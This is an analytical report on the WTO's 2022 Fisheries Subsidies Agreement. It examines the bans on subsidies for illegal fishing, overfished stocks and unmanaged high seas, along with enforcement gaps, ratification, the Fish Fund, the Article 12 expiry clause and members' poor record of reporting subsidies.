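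Under Article 3.4, B must withhold its subsidies for at least as long as the sanction or the listing lasts, "whichever is the longer". The minimum here is 30 months, which costs the owner 1.5 million dollars. B must also consider how serious the offence was and whether the owner has offended before, and it may withhold the money for longer. If the listing had begun three months after C's sanction, B would have to stop the payments for 33 months.

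Losing the subsidy raises the owner's bill for being caught from 400,000 dollars to 1.9 million. But the rule doesn't make getting caught more likely, and if the authorities catch only one such vessel in twenty, an owner who is tempted to fish illegally faces an expected cost of 95,000 dollars.

In *Laudable Agreement to End Fisheries Subsidies Has Big Loopholes*, Soule and McDaniel (2023) call the penalties weak because B need only take the gravity of the offence into account. They overlook the minimum period set in the same paragraph of the agreement, but their worry is still justified where the original sanction is short. If C had only fined the owner, and no regional body had listed the vessel, the sanction might have ended when the owner paid. B could then have resumed its subsidies almost at once.

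Moving the vessel to another flag would not help the owner, because B would still be the government paying the subsidy. But if C's finding names only the trawler and not the company that operates it, the wording seems to leave B free to subsidise the company's other boats. Naidu reports in the South Centre paper that a legal review with member governments identified the definition of "operator" as one of several unresolved points.

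The agreement also leaves unclear whether the listing binds B if B does not belong to the regional body that listed the vessel. Under Article 3, the listing triggers the ban, with no exception for members outside the body. Article 11.4 says that, "except as otherwise provided", the agreement does not bind a member to the decisions of a body it has not joined. C would argue that Article 3 does provide otherwise, and B would presumably disagree.

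The whole sequence depends on C's decision to investigate. Under a footnote to Article 3, no member has to open an investigation or make a finding. A finding by a coastal state outside the WTO does not count, since the text refers to a "coastal Member". If the trawler lands its catch in a fourth country whose officials have clear grounds to suspect it, that country can only inform B. B must consider the information but can decide what action to take, if any.

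Enforcement can provoke a political backlash even against a rich government with a strong legal system. Soule and McDaniel report that the US fisheries agency faced years of lawsuits and protest marches after it raided a seafood auction in Gloucester, Massachusetts, as part of a 2006 effort to stop illegal trade in cod. Its lead investigator lost his job. They also cite Thailand, which had won praise for its controls on illegal fishing and was considering loosening them under pressure from the industry. Under the agreement, a finding of illegal fishing also takes away the domestic fleet's subsidies, which gives officials another reason not to make one.

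### Recognising a stock as overfished

Article 4 bans subsidies for fishing an overfished stock. A coastal state can recognise a stock as overfished in its own waters, and a regional body can do so for the areas and species it manages. Flag states have no such power. The coastal state or regional body must base its decision on the "best scientific evidence available to it", wording that Irschlinger and Tipping compare with a similar duty in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A government therefore cannot ignore a survey it already holds, but it does not have to carry one out.

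When a fleet fishes in its own country's waters, the government paying the subsidy is also the coastal state, so it in effect decides whether its own payments are legal. Lee and Reinert report that some commentators see this self-determination as a limit on the article, while others point to complications when governments disagree about the evidence.

The ban also starts late. Soule and McDaniel point out that it does not cover a stock that boats are overfishing until the stock is already overfished. In the model fishery described earlier, the subsidy drives a healthy stock of 50,000 tonnes down to 30,000. Article 4 applies only after the stock has fallen below the authority's threshold and the authority has recognised this.

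The agreement leaves the threshold to the authority as well. If the government in the example counts the stock as overfished only below 25,000 tonnes, the stock will settle above that threshold and the subsidy will remain legal indefinitely, although it has cut the catch by 16%. The treaty's footnote on sustainable levels lets authorities measure stocks against maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year, or against "other reference points" suited to the data available. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Subsidies Agreement* (2025), a fact sheet from a group that campaigned for the deal, overstates the rule by describing maximum sustainable yield as a requirement.

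Even after an authority has recognised a stock as overfished, Article 4.3 lets a government keep subsidising fishing of that stock if "such subsidies or other measures are implemented to rebuild the stock". Irschlinger and Tipping read this as two exemptions. The first covers subsidies that themselves help the stock recover, such as payments for nets that let young fish escape. The second covers any subsidy, as long as some other measure is in place to rebuild the stock. Under the second exemption, a government could adopt a ten-year plan with smaller quotas for cod and go on paying for the cod fleet's fuel.

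The New Zealand analysis describes only the first half, but the words "or other measures" clearly support the broader reading. Article 4.3 does not require evidence that the plan works. It also does not explicitly require governments to show that their management measures exist, which the abandoned ban on overcapacity would have required.

The exception is sensible in principle, since a subsidy does no further harm to a stock if the government enforces a tight limit on the catch. But if the limit is not enforced, the same subsidy pays for more fishing of an already depleted stock. The drafters did not include a test of results, which would have distinguished these two cases.

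### High seas without a manager

The third ban, in Article 5.1, applies without any finding. It prohibits subsidies for fishing outside the jurisdiction of any coastal state and outside the competence of any regional body. No single state can regulate fishing on the high seas, so where no regional body has authority, nobody can show that the fishing is sustainable.

An earlier version referred to the "areas" of regional bodies. Negotiators extended the ban by changing this to "competence", which covers species as well as places. Many regional bodies manage only tuna and similar fish, so there may be no body managing squid in the same waters, and in that case a boat fishing for squid there must not receive subsidies. Pew notes that most squid, and most species living 200 to 1,000 metres down, are not managed by any regional body.

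The high-seas ban could matter a great deal to a subsidised squid fleet, and unlike the ban on subsidies for overfished stocks, it can apply before a stock declines. But the trade scholars Hoekman, Mavroidis and Sasmal, whom Lee and Reinert cite, conclude that it has limited practical relevance because so little of the world's catch comes from the high seas. They are probably right about the total tonnage.

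The collapse of pollock in the central Bering Sea illustrates the difference. According to Soule and McDaniel, the fishery would be one of the world's largest if it still existed. Overfishing destroyed it, and the stock has never recovered despite a moratorium declared in the 1990s. A ban that applied only once the stock was recognised as overfished would have come too late. A rule like Article 5.1 would have prohibited the subsidies from the start, because the fishing took place in a pocket of high seas between the American and Russian zones before governments had agreed on a body to manage it.

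Governments can lift the ban by giving a regional body responsibility for the area and species. Pew hopes this will encourage them to manage more of the high seas. It might, but Article 5.1 requires only that a body have competence, so even one with very loose catch limits would satisfy it.

Article 5 also contains two softer duties, which require governments to "take special care and exercise due restraint" when they subsidise vessels under another country's flag or fishing for stocks whose status is unknown. The agreement does not explain what a government must do to comply. For an unassessed stock, only this duty applies unless the vessel has fished illegally or no authority manages the waters.

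Under Article 11.1, governments may also pay disaster relief that would otherwise breach Article 5. The aid must be temporary, stay within the affected area and restore the fleet or fishery to no more than its pre-disaster size. Economic crises do not qualify, and the bans on subsidies for IUU fishing and overfished stocks still apply.

### Taking a subsidy to a panel

If B keeps paying the trawler, C can bring a case under Article 10. C has to show that a valid finding exists and that B continued to subsidise the vessel. It does not have to prove that it lost sales or that prices fell, because the agreement applies the SCM Agreement's procedure for prohibited subsidies, the strictest category. B's best defence would be that C skipped a required step or lacked relevant facts.

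Irschlinger and Tipping explain that C must first win its case and cannot simply impose an extra duty on B's fish. If B then fails to comply, C can ask for permission to take "appropriate countermeasures", a term that a later panel would have to interpret. But B could first stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. During the agreement's first two years, members also cannot challenge a developing country's subsidies for IUU fishing or overfished stocks in its own waters.

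Lee and Reinert add that litigation is expensive for small states, that retaliation by a small market does little damage to a large one, and that subsidy cases already have some of the worst compliance rates in WTO history.

A member would find it harder still to challenge a government that avoids making findings. WTO law normally allows a "non-violation" complaint, in which a member argues that another has deprived it of an expected benefit without breaking any rule. The agreement excludes such complaints, which appears to close the most obvious legal route against a coastal state that deliberately does not assess its stocks or investigate its illegal boats.

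Panels also may not rule on disputed maritime boundaries. Suppose C and a neighbour both claim the waters where C caught the trawler. B argues that C was not the coastal state there and had no power to make the finding. To answer, the panel would have to decide whose waters they are, which Article 11.2 forbids. Irschlinger and Tipping note that the wording seems to let any WTO member raise such a claim, even one with no stake in the boundary. A panel can still rule on points that do not depend on the boundary.

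This gap is most serious where the incentive to overfish is strong. Soule and McDaniel observe that territorial disputes such as those in the South China Sea encourage unsustainable fishing, because a government can use a record of fishing to support its claim. Subsidies that keep a fleet in disputed waters serve a territorial purpose as well as an economic one, and a panel can do little about them.

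### How many findings there are

Irschlinger and Tipping report that the combined IUU lists of regional bodies held only about 335 vessels on 14 February 2023, in a world fleet of millions of boats, most of them small. Public information on findings by coastal and flag states is patchy, so the total number of vessels that could trigger the ban is unknown. The same guide cites an estimate that IUU fishing causes economic losses of up to 50 billion dollars a year. Losses from an activity that people try to hide are hard to estimate, but even a fraction of that figure would suggest that the lists cover a small part of the problem. A listed vessel may also never have received a subsidy.

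Most subsidised fishing is legal, so better policing would leave most subsidies untouched. Manuel Barange, a senior FAO official, says in Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries", and that people find it easy to blame illegal fishing instead.

Far more information exists about stocks, though its quality varies. The FAO's 2025 review classified 2,570 marine stocks, many more than its earlier reviews, and sorted them into three tiers according to the evidence available. Tier 1 stocks have traditional assessments that the FAO considers reliable. Research Outreach (2023) describes the other two tiers. Tier 2 stocks lack such assessments but have reliable catch records and some measure of abundance or fishing effort, which scientists use in simpler models to infer the stocks' condition. Tier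 3 stocks have too little information for a model, so experts weigh whatever evidence they can find.

The figure of 2,570 is therefore not a count of full assessments, and it does not show what share of the world's stocks it covers. FAO's *Developing new approaches to global stock status assessment and fishery production* (2014) stated that most stocks had no assessment, often because data and money were lacking. Coverage has since grown, but cost is still an obstacle. According to Mongabay, the FAO's 2026 report warns that managing low-value stocks the way richer fisheries manage theirs could be financially crippling.

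In law, a stock is overfished only if the coastal state or regional body responsible for it has recognised it as such. The FAO's 2026 report counts 37.6% of stocks as overfished, but its classifications do not trigger the ban. Trade officials also cannot easily check the FAO's classifications against those of governments and regional bodies. Soule and McDaniel wrote in 2023 that the FAO reported on stocks by region, not by country, and that many governments did not even publish the names of their licensed vessels. They named the US fisheries agency and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments around the North Atlantic, as two of the best public sources on stocks in national waters.

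The share of stocks fished sustainably fell from 64.5% to 62.4% between the FAO's last two reports, according to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries (MSC 2026). The FAO changed its method and added stocks between the two, so part of the fall may be due to the new way of counting. The differences between regions are much larger. According to Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial*, the 2025 review found that more than 85% of stocks are sustainable off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, and in Australia and New Zealand. Off northwest Africa, more than half are overfished.

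There is a similar divide among tuna stocks. Just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, according to *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026), but many small stocks have very little data. Article 4 is therefore easiest to apply where governments can afford good science, which is often where there are fewer overfished stocks to protect.

### Who has a reason to make a finding

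In the South Centre paper, Naidu first criticises the rules for letting governments judge their own fleets. A government that subsidises its fleet will be under pressure at home not to make findings that cost the fleet money. Naidu also argues that the rules on IUU fishing take effect only after a formal finding, when the fish are already gone, and that members with strong monitoring can use the rebuilding exception to justify continued subsidies, while poorer members struggle to produce the evidence.

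According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How U.S. Influence Can End Harmful Fisheries Subsidies* (2024), China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States provide 58% of the world's fishing subsidies, and all five had accepted the agreement by June 2024. How much of that money they must stop paying depends partly on how they manage their fish stocks. A government with regular stock assessments and rebuilding plans may have to change very little. New Zealand's officials concluded that their country could comply without changing any law or policy. New Zealand's case is unusually easy, however, because it generally pays no direct subsidies to its fishing industry.

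Defenders of the agreement reply that fisheries experts work for governments and regional bodies, and that trade lawyers in Geneva would make worse decisions. Members also resisted the main alternative, a review by FAO experts, when the 2007 draft proposed it. Pew emphasises that WTO law links subsidies to fisheries management for the first time. Some members previously had no duty to rebuild overfished stocks, and any member that wants to keep subsidising fishing of those stocks now needs measures to rebuild them. Lee and Reinert, who criticise much else in the agreement, call Article 4 a landmark that could guide the WTO on other issues beyond trade.

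Pew also expects the bans to encourage better monitoring, but whether they do will depend on who pays the subsidy. A government that subsidises fishing in its own waters gains little from closer monitoring, since it may have to cut payments or adopt a rebuilding plan after a new survey. A coastal state whose waters attract other countries' subsidised fleets has more reason to monitor, because a finding against a vessel now lets it act against the subsidy as well as the vessel. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade expects the IUU ban to help Pacific island countries deal with illegal fishing by distant-water fleets.

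That is the most promising use of the design, but it has limits. Small administrations may not have the money for patrols and surveys. Some of these countries also earn income from access fees, and a government may hesitate to declare a stock overfished when the fleet that would lose its subsidies pays those fees.

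## How the agreement came into force, who pays for it and how it could expire

The 2022 Agreement could enter into force only once two-thirds of the members had accepted it, which took three years and three months from the day ministers adopted it. Its entry into force started the four-year period in the expiry clause.

### From adoption to law

The two-thirds threshold rose from 110 members to 111 when the WTO grew from 164 members to 166. An acceptance by the European Union counts as one for each of its member states, under a footnote to the WTO's *Protocol Amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2022), the legal document that governments accept. The acceptance the EU deposited in June 2023 therefore counted as 27, almost a quarter of the number needed.

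The United States, Canada, Iceland, Seychelles, Singapore and Switzerland accepted the agreement before the EU did, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Landmark Agreement Curbing Harmful Fisheries Subsidies Awaits Ratification A Year After Adoption* (2023). Progress then slowed. Omnitrans' *Four more WTO members formally accept the WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2024) puts the total at 60 on 14 February 2024. In late June 2025 the agreement was still nine acceptances short of the number it needed, and only about a third of African states had ratified it, according to Daily Maverick (2025). Nepal's acceptance that August brought the total to 108, Marine Technology News reported. Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Viet Nam deposited their acceptances on 15 September 2025, bringing the total to 112, one more than needed, according to PBS's *WTO global agreement aimed at reducing overfishing takes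 effect*.

The threshold counts governments, whatever the size of their fleets. Nepal and Switzerland have no coast, yet each counted for as much as China.

Every member had let the text pass in 2022, but delays like this are common because governments often agree to a text in Geneva and then do nothing about it at home. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) points out that the whole membership has never ratified a new WTO agreement or amendment. An amendment to the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which makes it easier for poor countries to import patented medicines, took effect in 2017, but Ghana still applies the original version while neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire applies the amended one.

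The 2022 Agreement binds only the WTO members that have accepted it, though official notices and news reports often describe it as binding multilateral rules, which could suggest that it binds all 166. In November 2026, 42 members, with almost 20% of the world's sea catch between them, had still not accepted it, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). One of them is Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, which can, without breaking the agreement, subsidise a vessel that a neighbour has caught fishing illegally. Indonesia also has no duty to report under the agreement.

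The text does not settle whether findings by a WTO member that has not accepted the agreement count against other members. If Indonesia, which has not accepted it, catches a subsidised foreign trawler in its waters, it is a "coastal Member" in the sense that it belongs to the WTO. But the subsidising government could reply that it owes Indonesia nothing under an agreement Indonesia has not accepted.

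### Why India accepted

India's refusal of the draft text in 2022 helped remove the ban on subsidies that add to overcapacity. On 20 July 2026 India became the 123rd member to accept what was left. Outlook Business sets out the case for acceptance. The agreement doesn't cover fish farming, and farmed shrimp makes up most of India's seafood exports. India has few industrial fleets, and in 2025 it issued its own rules for fishing in its EEZ and guidelines for its vessels on the high seas. Acceptance may also help exporters sell to foreign buyers who ask for proof that seafood is sustainable.

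Krishnan and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2*, add bargaining reasons for India to accept the agreement. Krishnan is a former scientist at a state fisheries institute, and Gopalakrishnan is a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute. They stress that the agreement has no general ban on support for fuel, fishing gear or ice. India's demand for a 25-year transition concerns only the second phase, the continuing talks on overcapacity and overfishing, so India could accept the 2022 Agreement without dropping that demand. Accepting it also answered critics who called India obstructionist.

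They go too far in saying that traditional boats near the coast do not engage in IUU fishing, because the definition includes failing to report a catch. But this exposes India to little risk, since India itself would make most findings about Indian boats in its waters.

India therefore gained some goodwill while giving up little, and it kept its veto over the next set of rules. Its acceptance is weak evidence about whether it will agree to limits on fuel or boatbuilding subsidies.

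### The grace period in coastal waters

For two years, developing countries' subsidies for fishing in the exclusive economic zone cannot be legally challenged under the bans on subsidies for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing and for fishing overfished stocks (Articles 3.8 and 4.4). This exemption does not extend to the ban on subsidies for fishing on the unmanaged high seas, which has applied in full from the start.

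The two years of protection run from the agreement's entry into force, regardless of when a country accepted it, so they end in mid-September 2027 for everybody. Brazil and Kenya got the full two years, India got just under 14 months, and a developing country that accepts in 2028 will get none. The fixed date gives a government that is still preparing its laws a reason to accept early, but after September 2027 it may discourage some of the remaining countries from accepting.

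The subsidies are exempt only from "actions based on" the two bans and the article on disputes, which is narrower than suspending the rules. Other members cannot bring a case, but the separate duty to have laws that stop subsidies for IUU fishing still applies. A cautious government would use the two years to prepare. In the South Centre paper, Naidu doubts that this is enough, because earlier time-limited exemptions failed to close gaps where monitoring and reporting were weak.

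### The Fish Fund

Article 7 provides that developing countries will receive help carrying out the agreement, but it does not require any government to pay for that help. The money is to come from a fund that relies on voluntary contributions and may not use the WTO's regular budget. The WTO set up this Fish Fund in November 2022 and runs it with the FAO, the World Bank Group and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects. The fund could not make grants until the agreement came into force.

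Any developing or least developed member that has deposited its acceptance of the agreement may apply for a grant from the Fish Fund. SUFE's *Fish Fund extends deadline of second Call for Proposals to 8 May* (2026) and fundsforNGOs describe two sizes of grant. A preparation grant of up to 50,000 dollars pays for a study of what the country needs to do. Once such a study is complete, a project grant of up to 300,000 dollars can pay for the work itself.

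The early grants mostly paid for advice. SeafoodSource's *WTO hands out first tranche of grants to help developing countries* reports that Gabon and Haiti sought advisers to find legal and technical gaps in their controls on illegal fishing. Nigeria and Kenya each asked for $49,500, Nigeria to assess how it governs its fisheries and Kenya to look for gaps in its laws. Oman, a high-income country, received money for a consultant because it classes itself as a developing country.

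| Round | Grants | Amount (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 26 | 2.9 million |
| July 2026 | 17 | 2.2 million |
| Total | 43 | 5.1 million |

African members received 14 of these grants, worth about 1.6 million dollars, according to allAfrica's *WTO Fish Fund to Support Nigeria, Others in Implementing Agreement* (2026). The WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) reports that the grants were helping 41 members by October 2026 and that the fund expected to invite the next applications in 2027.

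Governments had promised more than that. In March 2026 fundsforNGOs (2026) put contributions, commitments and pledges from 18 members at 15.7 million Swiss francs, or over 20 million dollars. This total doesn't separate money received from money still to come. A 2024 WTO notice that ICSF republished did, reporting that the fund had received more than 12 million francs and that donors had publicly pledged another 2 million. Most of the promised money had thus arrived before the agreement came into force.

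The 18 listed contributors include the EU, Japan and South Korea, three of the five largest subsidisers of fishing. The other two, China and the United States, are not on the list, although SeafoodSource names the United States as a contributor. The contributions are small. Naidu lists about 1 million euros from the EU, 1 million dollars from South Korea and 90 million yen (roughly 760,000 francs) from Japan.

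Naidu calls the fund modest beside the subsidies it is supposed to help reform. Its 20 million dollars is less than a thousandth of the 22.2 billion that governments spend each year on capacity-enhancing subsidies. But this comparison isn't a good measure of need, because the fund pays for laws, data and administration, and stopping a subsidy saves a government money.

The fund has about 15 million dollars left if every donor pays. If its preparation grants succeed, giving each of the 41 members now receiving help one project grant of the maximum size, 300,000 dollars, would cost 12.3 million. That would leave little for countries that accept the agreement later. A grant of that size can pay for a catch database or a team of legal drafters, but not for the years of sea patrols and stock surveys that many of these countries lack.

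Zhao, a researcher at the University of Macau, finds in *Promoting sustainable fishing* that the fund's income is unpredictable, its application process is hard for small administrations, and its criteria for choosing between proposals are vague. Zhao recommends simpler forms, clearer priorities and steadier funding. Naidu objects to the conditions on access and says it is unclear whether the fund will prioritise infrastructure.

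At the July 2026 meeting, WTO deputy head Jennifer Nordquist said that the grants were delivering results in six regions after less than ten months, and that the preparation grants would lead to more projects. That is a fair answer to the charge that poor countries cannot get access, since 41 of them have, but it doesn't address the complaint that the money is unpredictable. A ministry that hires staff with a one-off grant must find their wages elsewhere when the grant runs out.

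### What Article 12 requires

Under the expiry clause, the agreement "shall stand immediately terminated" if members have not adopted "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of its entry into force, unless the General Council decides otherwise. The four years end on 15 September 2029, and nobody has to propose or approve the termination.

The WTO's textiles agreement ended in 2005 on a date its drafters had set, so Naidu is not quite right that no other WTO agreement on trade in goods ends automatically. The fisheries clause differs in making the agreement's survival depend on the result of another negotiation.

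Members have four ways to deal with the deadline, counting inaction.

| Action before the deadline | Agreement it needs | Effect on the 2022 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt comprehensive rules | Consensus in practice | It continues |
| Decide in the General Council to keep it | Consensus in practice | It continues on the terms of the decision |
| Amend Article 12 | Acceptance by two-thirds of members | It continues for members that accept the amendment |
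| Do nothing | None | It ends |

The clause depends on two words that the agreement does not define. "Adopted" is the easier one to interpret. Naidu concludes that adopting new rules would keep the 2022 Agreement in force even if no government had accepted them. Ministers could therefore approve new rules in August 2029 and keep the old ones permanently, even if the new ones took years to gain acceptance from two-thirds of members or never did.

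The word "comprehensive" is harder to interpret. The ministers' decision of June 2022, reproduced in the UK government's *Protocol amending Marrakesh Agreement Establishing WTO Agreement Fisheries Subsidies* (2023), recalls an earlier mandate for "comprehensive and effective disciplines", but Article 12 omits "effective". Naidu argues that this may have weakened the requirement, so that a broad package full of exemptions could meet it even if it did little to curb subsidies.

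The agreement does not specify who decides whether new rules are "comprehensive". If all members approved a package and stated that it satisfied Article 12, a later challenge would probably fail. Without such a statement, a government facing a complaint in 2030 could argue that the new rules were not comprehensive and that the 2022 Agreement had therefore already lapsed, and a panel would have to decide what "comprehensive" means.

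### How one member could block a rescue

If the second phase fails, the General Council can decide to keep the three existing bans. But all 166 members sit on the Council, including those that never accepted the agreement. Even if most members wanted to keep the bans, Indonesia could object to prolonging rules that do not bind it. Under the usual practice of consensus, that one objection would block the decision, and the agreement would end without a vote.

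The members bound by the fisheries agreement could in theory outvote the rest, because Article 12 does not exclude the majority vote that the Marrakesh Agreement allows when consensus fails. But many developing countries defend consensus and might resist a vote even if they wanted the fisheries agreement to survive.

Amending Article 12 would be slower. Acceptance by two-thirds of members should be enough, because Article 12 is not among the few provisions for which the Marrakesh Agreement requires every member to accept an amendment. Naidu, however, suggests that a change affecting rights and obligations would need every member's acceptance. Even the two-thirds threshold would require 111 acceptances before September 2029, and the original agreement took more than three years to collect that many.

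Members have already let temporary WTO subsidy rules lapse once. The SCM Agreement originally protected some subsidies from legal challenge, including certain aid for research and for adapting factories to new environmental rules. That protection was to last five years unless members agreed to extend it. They did not, and it lapsed at the end of 1999.

### Whether the threat moves anyone

A deadline puts pressure on a government only if it would lose something when the deadline passes. Let v be the value a government places on keeping the 2022 Agreement, and c the net cost to it of the second-phase rules. Let p be the probability that the General Council would save the agreement anyway. A government that blocks the new rules then expects to lose (1 − p)v. The threat can change its mind only if

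(1 − p)v > c.

A government for which v is 10 and c is 6 should accept the new rules if it is sure that the agreement won't be extended, because it would lose 10 by blocking them. If it thinks an extension is as likely as not, its expected loss from blocking is only 5, so it should hold out. Hope of an extension therefore reduces the pressure of the deadline even on governments that value the agreement.

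The governments that most need persuading seem to have a low v and a high c. SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* reports that the United States, Indonesia and India oppose the present second-phase proposals. Indonesia has accepted no duties under the 2022 Agreement, so if the agreement expired, it would lose only the benefit of other countries' restraint. India would lose a reputational gain that is probably worth less to it than its freedom to subsidise small boats. The United States accepted the agreement early but has not contributed to the Fish Fund. This suggests that the three governments have less reason to worry about the deadline than the agreement's supporters do, though it does not prove that they want the agreement to expire.

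Expiry would help governments whose subsidies the agreement bans, such as those paying for squid fishing on unmanaged high seas. It would also relieve members that find the reporting duties a burden. The clearest losers would be coastal states that want to act against foreign fleets' subsidies. Countries with Fish Fund projects under way could also lose their support, since the fund exists to help carry out the agreement.

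The deadline could also weaken enforcement before it arrives. Other members cannot challenge developing countries' subsidies in coastal waters until September 2027, two years before the agreement could expire. A government that faces a complaint in 2028 could contest it, appeal to the empty Appellate Body and wait to see whether the agreement survives.

Naidu nevertheless recommends keeping the clause. WTO rules are very hard to change once in force, and without an end date the large subsidisers could keep an incomplete agreement forever and lose interest in completing it. The clause gives developing countries a way out if the bans prove unfair or the Fish Fund runs out of money. Naidu wants similar clauses in future WTO agreements, together with regular reviews.

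At the General Council in July 2025, one member proposed separating the agreement's survival from the second phase. It argued that continued deadlock could otherwise paralyse the membership, and it wanted to preserve the fisheries committee and the fund. Many members thought the question could wait at least until the Ministerial Conference after the one held in March 2026. Trade β Blog expects that later conference in 2028.

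Naidu's worry that an incomplete agreement could become permanent is reasonable, but the expiry clause is a poor remedy. It mainly puts pressure on members that value the 2022 Agreement, and most of them already want stricter rules. Opponents of stricter rules can simply wait. As September 2029 approaches, the members that want to keep the Agreement will have reason to accept a weak text that can pass as comprehensive, or to offer opponents concessions in return for their consent to an extension.

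Removing the clause now would take away that leverage, but also the only fixed date by which members must return to the overcapacity ban. The General Council could instead extend the agreement for a few years at a time. That would keep a deadline in place, though each extension would make governments more confident of the next and so reduce the pressure. Extensions would also give members time to judge the agreement on evidence, since the first full review of how it works is not due until September 2030, a year after it may have ended.

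## Reporting subsidies to the WTO and how many governments do it

To judge the 2022 Agreement by evidence, members need to know which governments still pay which subsidies, and they depend largely on those governments to tell them. Exporters soon learn what tariff a country charges, but a fuel rebate for trawlers may appear only in a ministry's accounts. In the earlier example, country C could not have acted against country B's payments to the trawler without knowing about them. The WTO therefore requires members to send formal reports, called notifications, about their laws and subsidies. Fewer than half of the members have filed the latest general report on subsidies.

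### What governments have to report

Before the WTO existed, Article XVI of the GATT required governments to report any subsidy that increased exports or reduced imports, which the trade law scholar Rubini describes as a basic obligation of transparency. Article 25 of the SCM Agreement now requires a report on every specific subsidy. *Options for Improving the Transparency of Fisheries Subsidies* (Appleton, 2017) lists what each report must contain: the subsidy's form, amount, purpose and duration, and statistics that let others estimate its effect on trade. Article 25 sets a deadline of 30 June each year, but in practice full reports are due every second year, most recently in 2025. A government that believes it has nothing to report files a "nil" notification (Valencia).

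Members review these reports in the Committee on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the subsidies committee). Any member can send written questions about a report, and the reporting government must answer "as quickly as possible", but there is no fixed deadline. If a government has left out a subsidy, another member can ask it to report the subsidy. If it still does not, that member can bring the matter to the committee, a step trade lawyers call counter-notification.

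The SCM Agreement sets no penalty for failing to report. A member could in theory start a dispute over a missing report, but Appleton thinks this is unlikely unless the subsidy had done enormous damage to that member's trade.

In April 2017 the United States announced that it had counter-notified more than 470 Chinese subsidies, 44 of them in fishing. By then, only the United States and the EU had ever used the procedure. According to Appleton, governments rarely use it because few have the staff to search another country's laws and budgets, and because the target may respond by counter-notifying their subsidies. A counter-notification puts a subsidy on record, but it cannot make the other government confirm the details or stop paying.

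China does file reports, and the committee was reviewing its 2025 report in October 2026. Counts of missing reports therefore do not capture the gap the United States alleged, in which a government reports some programmes and leaves out others.

### The record since 1995

The committee's chair regularly announces how many reports are missing. In October 2016, 89 members had not filed the report due in June 2015 (Williams, 2016, *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies*). The number fell to 79 in 2017. It later fell to 62, according to Atieno in Science Africa. All Ag News' *Half of WTO Members Haven’t Filed Subsidy Reports* gives 57, or about a third of the membership, at a later meeting.

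Filing for later years has followed a similar pattern. About 90 members had not filed for 2023 by April 2024, according to Third World Network, and 78 still had not filed two years later, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency*. For 2025, the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) counts 73 members that had filed by 30 October 2026 and 93 that had not.

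| Report due in June | Members missing at an earlier count | Members missing at a later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 63 (October 2016) | 55 |
| 2015 | 89 (October 2016) | 57 |
| 2017 | 77 | 67 |
| 2019 | 80 | – |
| 2021 | – | 80 (April 2026) |
| 2023 | about 90 (April 2024) | 78 (April 2026) |
| 2025 | 100 (April 2026) | 93 (October 2026) |

At the committee's October 2026 meeting, its chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, said that the share of members filing subsidy reports had fallen from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. That comparison probably overstates the recent decline, because governments have had three decades to file late reports for 1995. Sixteen months after each deadline, 46% of members had filed for 2015 and 44% for 2025.

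Governments have become worse at filing overdue reports. More than three years after the 2013 deadline, 63 members had not filed, compared with 80 nearly five years after the 2021 deadline. Some reports arrive too late to be of much use to anyone deciding whether to challenge a subsidy. All Ag News describes a meeting where the committee reviewed Gabon's report for 2009 alongside other members' reports for 2019.

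### Why governments do not report

Appleton lists several causes. Trade ministries may be short of staff, or have to translate documents into one of the WTO's official languages. Officials may not know whether a programme counts as a specific subsidy, and regional governments may not report their spending to them. Some governments lack the political will, and others fear that a report will expose an illegal subsidy.

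If governments fail to report mainly because they lack resources, help should lead to more reports, as it did in Tonga. At a three-day workshop supported by the Fish Fund in May 2026, officials from several agencies drew up the country's first inventory of fishing subsidies and prepared a notification, according to World Trade Scanner's *Tonga Submits First WTO Fisheries Subsidy Notification*. But when the WTO secretariat invited 33 developing countries to a similar project on general subsidy reports for November 2026, only nine had said by late October that they would take part. The low response suggests that many governments give reporting a low priority even when somebody else does part of the work, though a lack of resources could also explain it, since workshops take up staff time too.

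Fear seems to explain incomplete reports better than missing ones. China, the EU, Japan and South Korea, four of the five largest subsidisers of fishing, have all filed for 2025, although they have more to hide than most. Appleton also finds that very few WTO disputes have used evidence from the defendant's own reports. Companies more often use the reports to lobby for countervailing duties, which are extra import taxes that offset a foreign subsidy. The US government treats these duties as one of its two principal tools against foreign subsidies, according to USTR and US Department of Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025). A government whose subsidised firms export to the United States therefore has much more reason to describe its programmes vaguely or leave some out than one whose fishers sell their catch locally.

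Because there is no penalty for failing to report, even a small burden or fear can be enough to stop a government from filing. The lack of a penalty applies to every government, so it cannot explain why some report and others do not. Ninety-three members had not sent even a nil report, which needs no figures, though an honest one still requires someone to ask every ministry about its subsidies.

### Penalties or help

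In November 2018 the United States proposed penalties for members that repeatedly fail to report, and a US-led group pursued the idea in 2019. These "administrative measures" would have included barring such a member's delegates from chairing WTO bodies. IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist* describes objections from the African Group, Cuba and India, and a separate proposal to make governments answer questions about their subsidies within 60 days.

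The South Centre argued against penalties in *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO and the US November 2018* (2019). It said that countries that chronically lack capacity will struggle with the WTO's complex requirements until their institutions develop, even if they are penalized. It preferred incentives and lighter obligations for poorer members.

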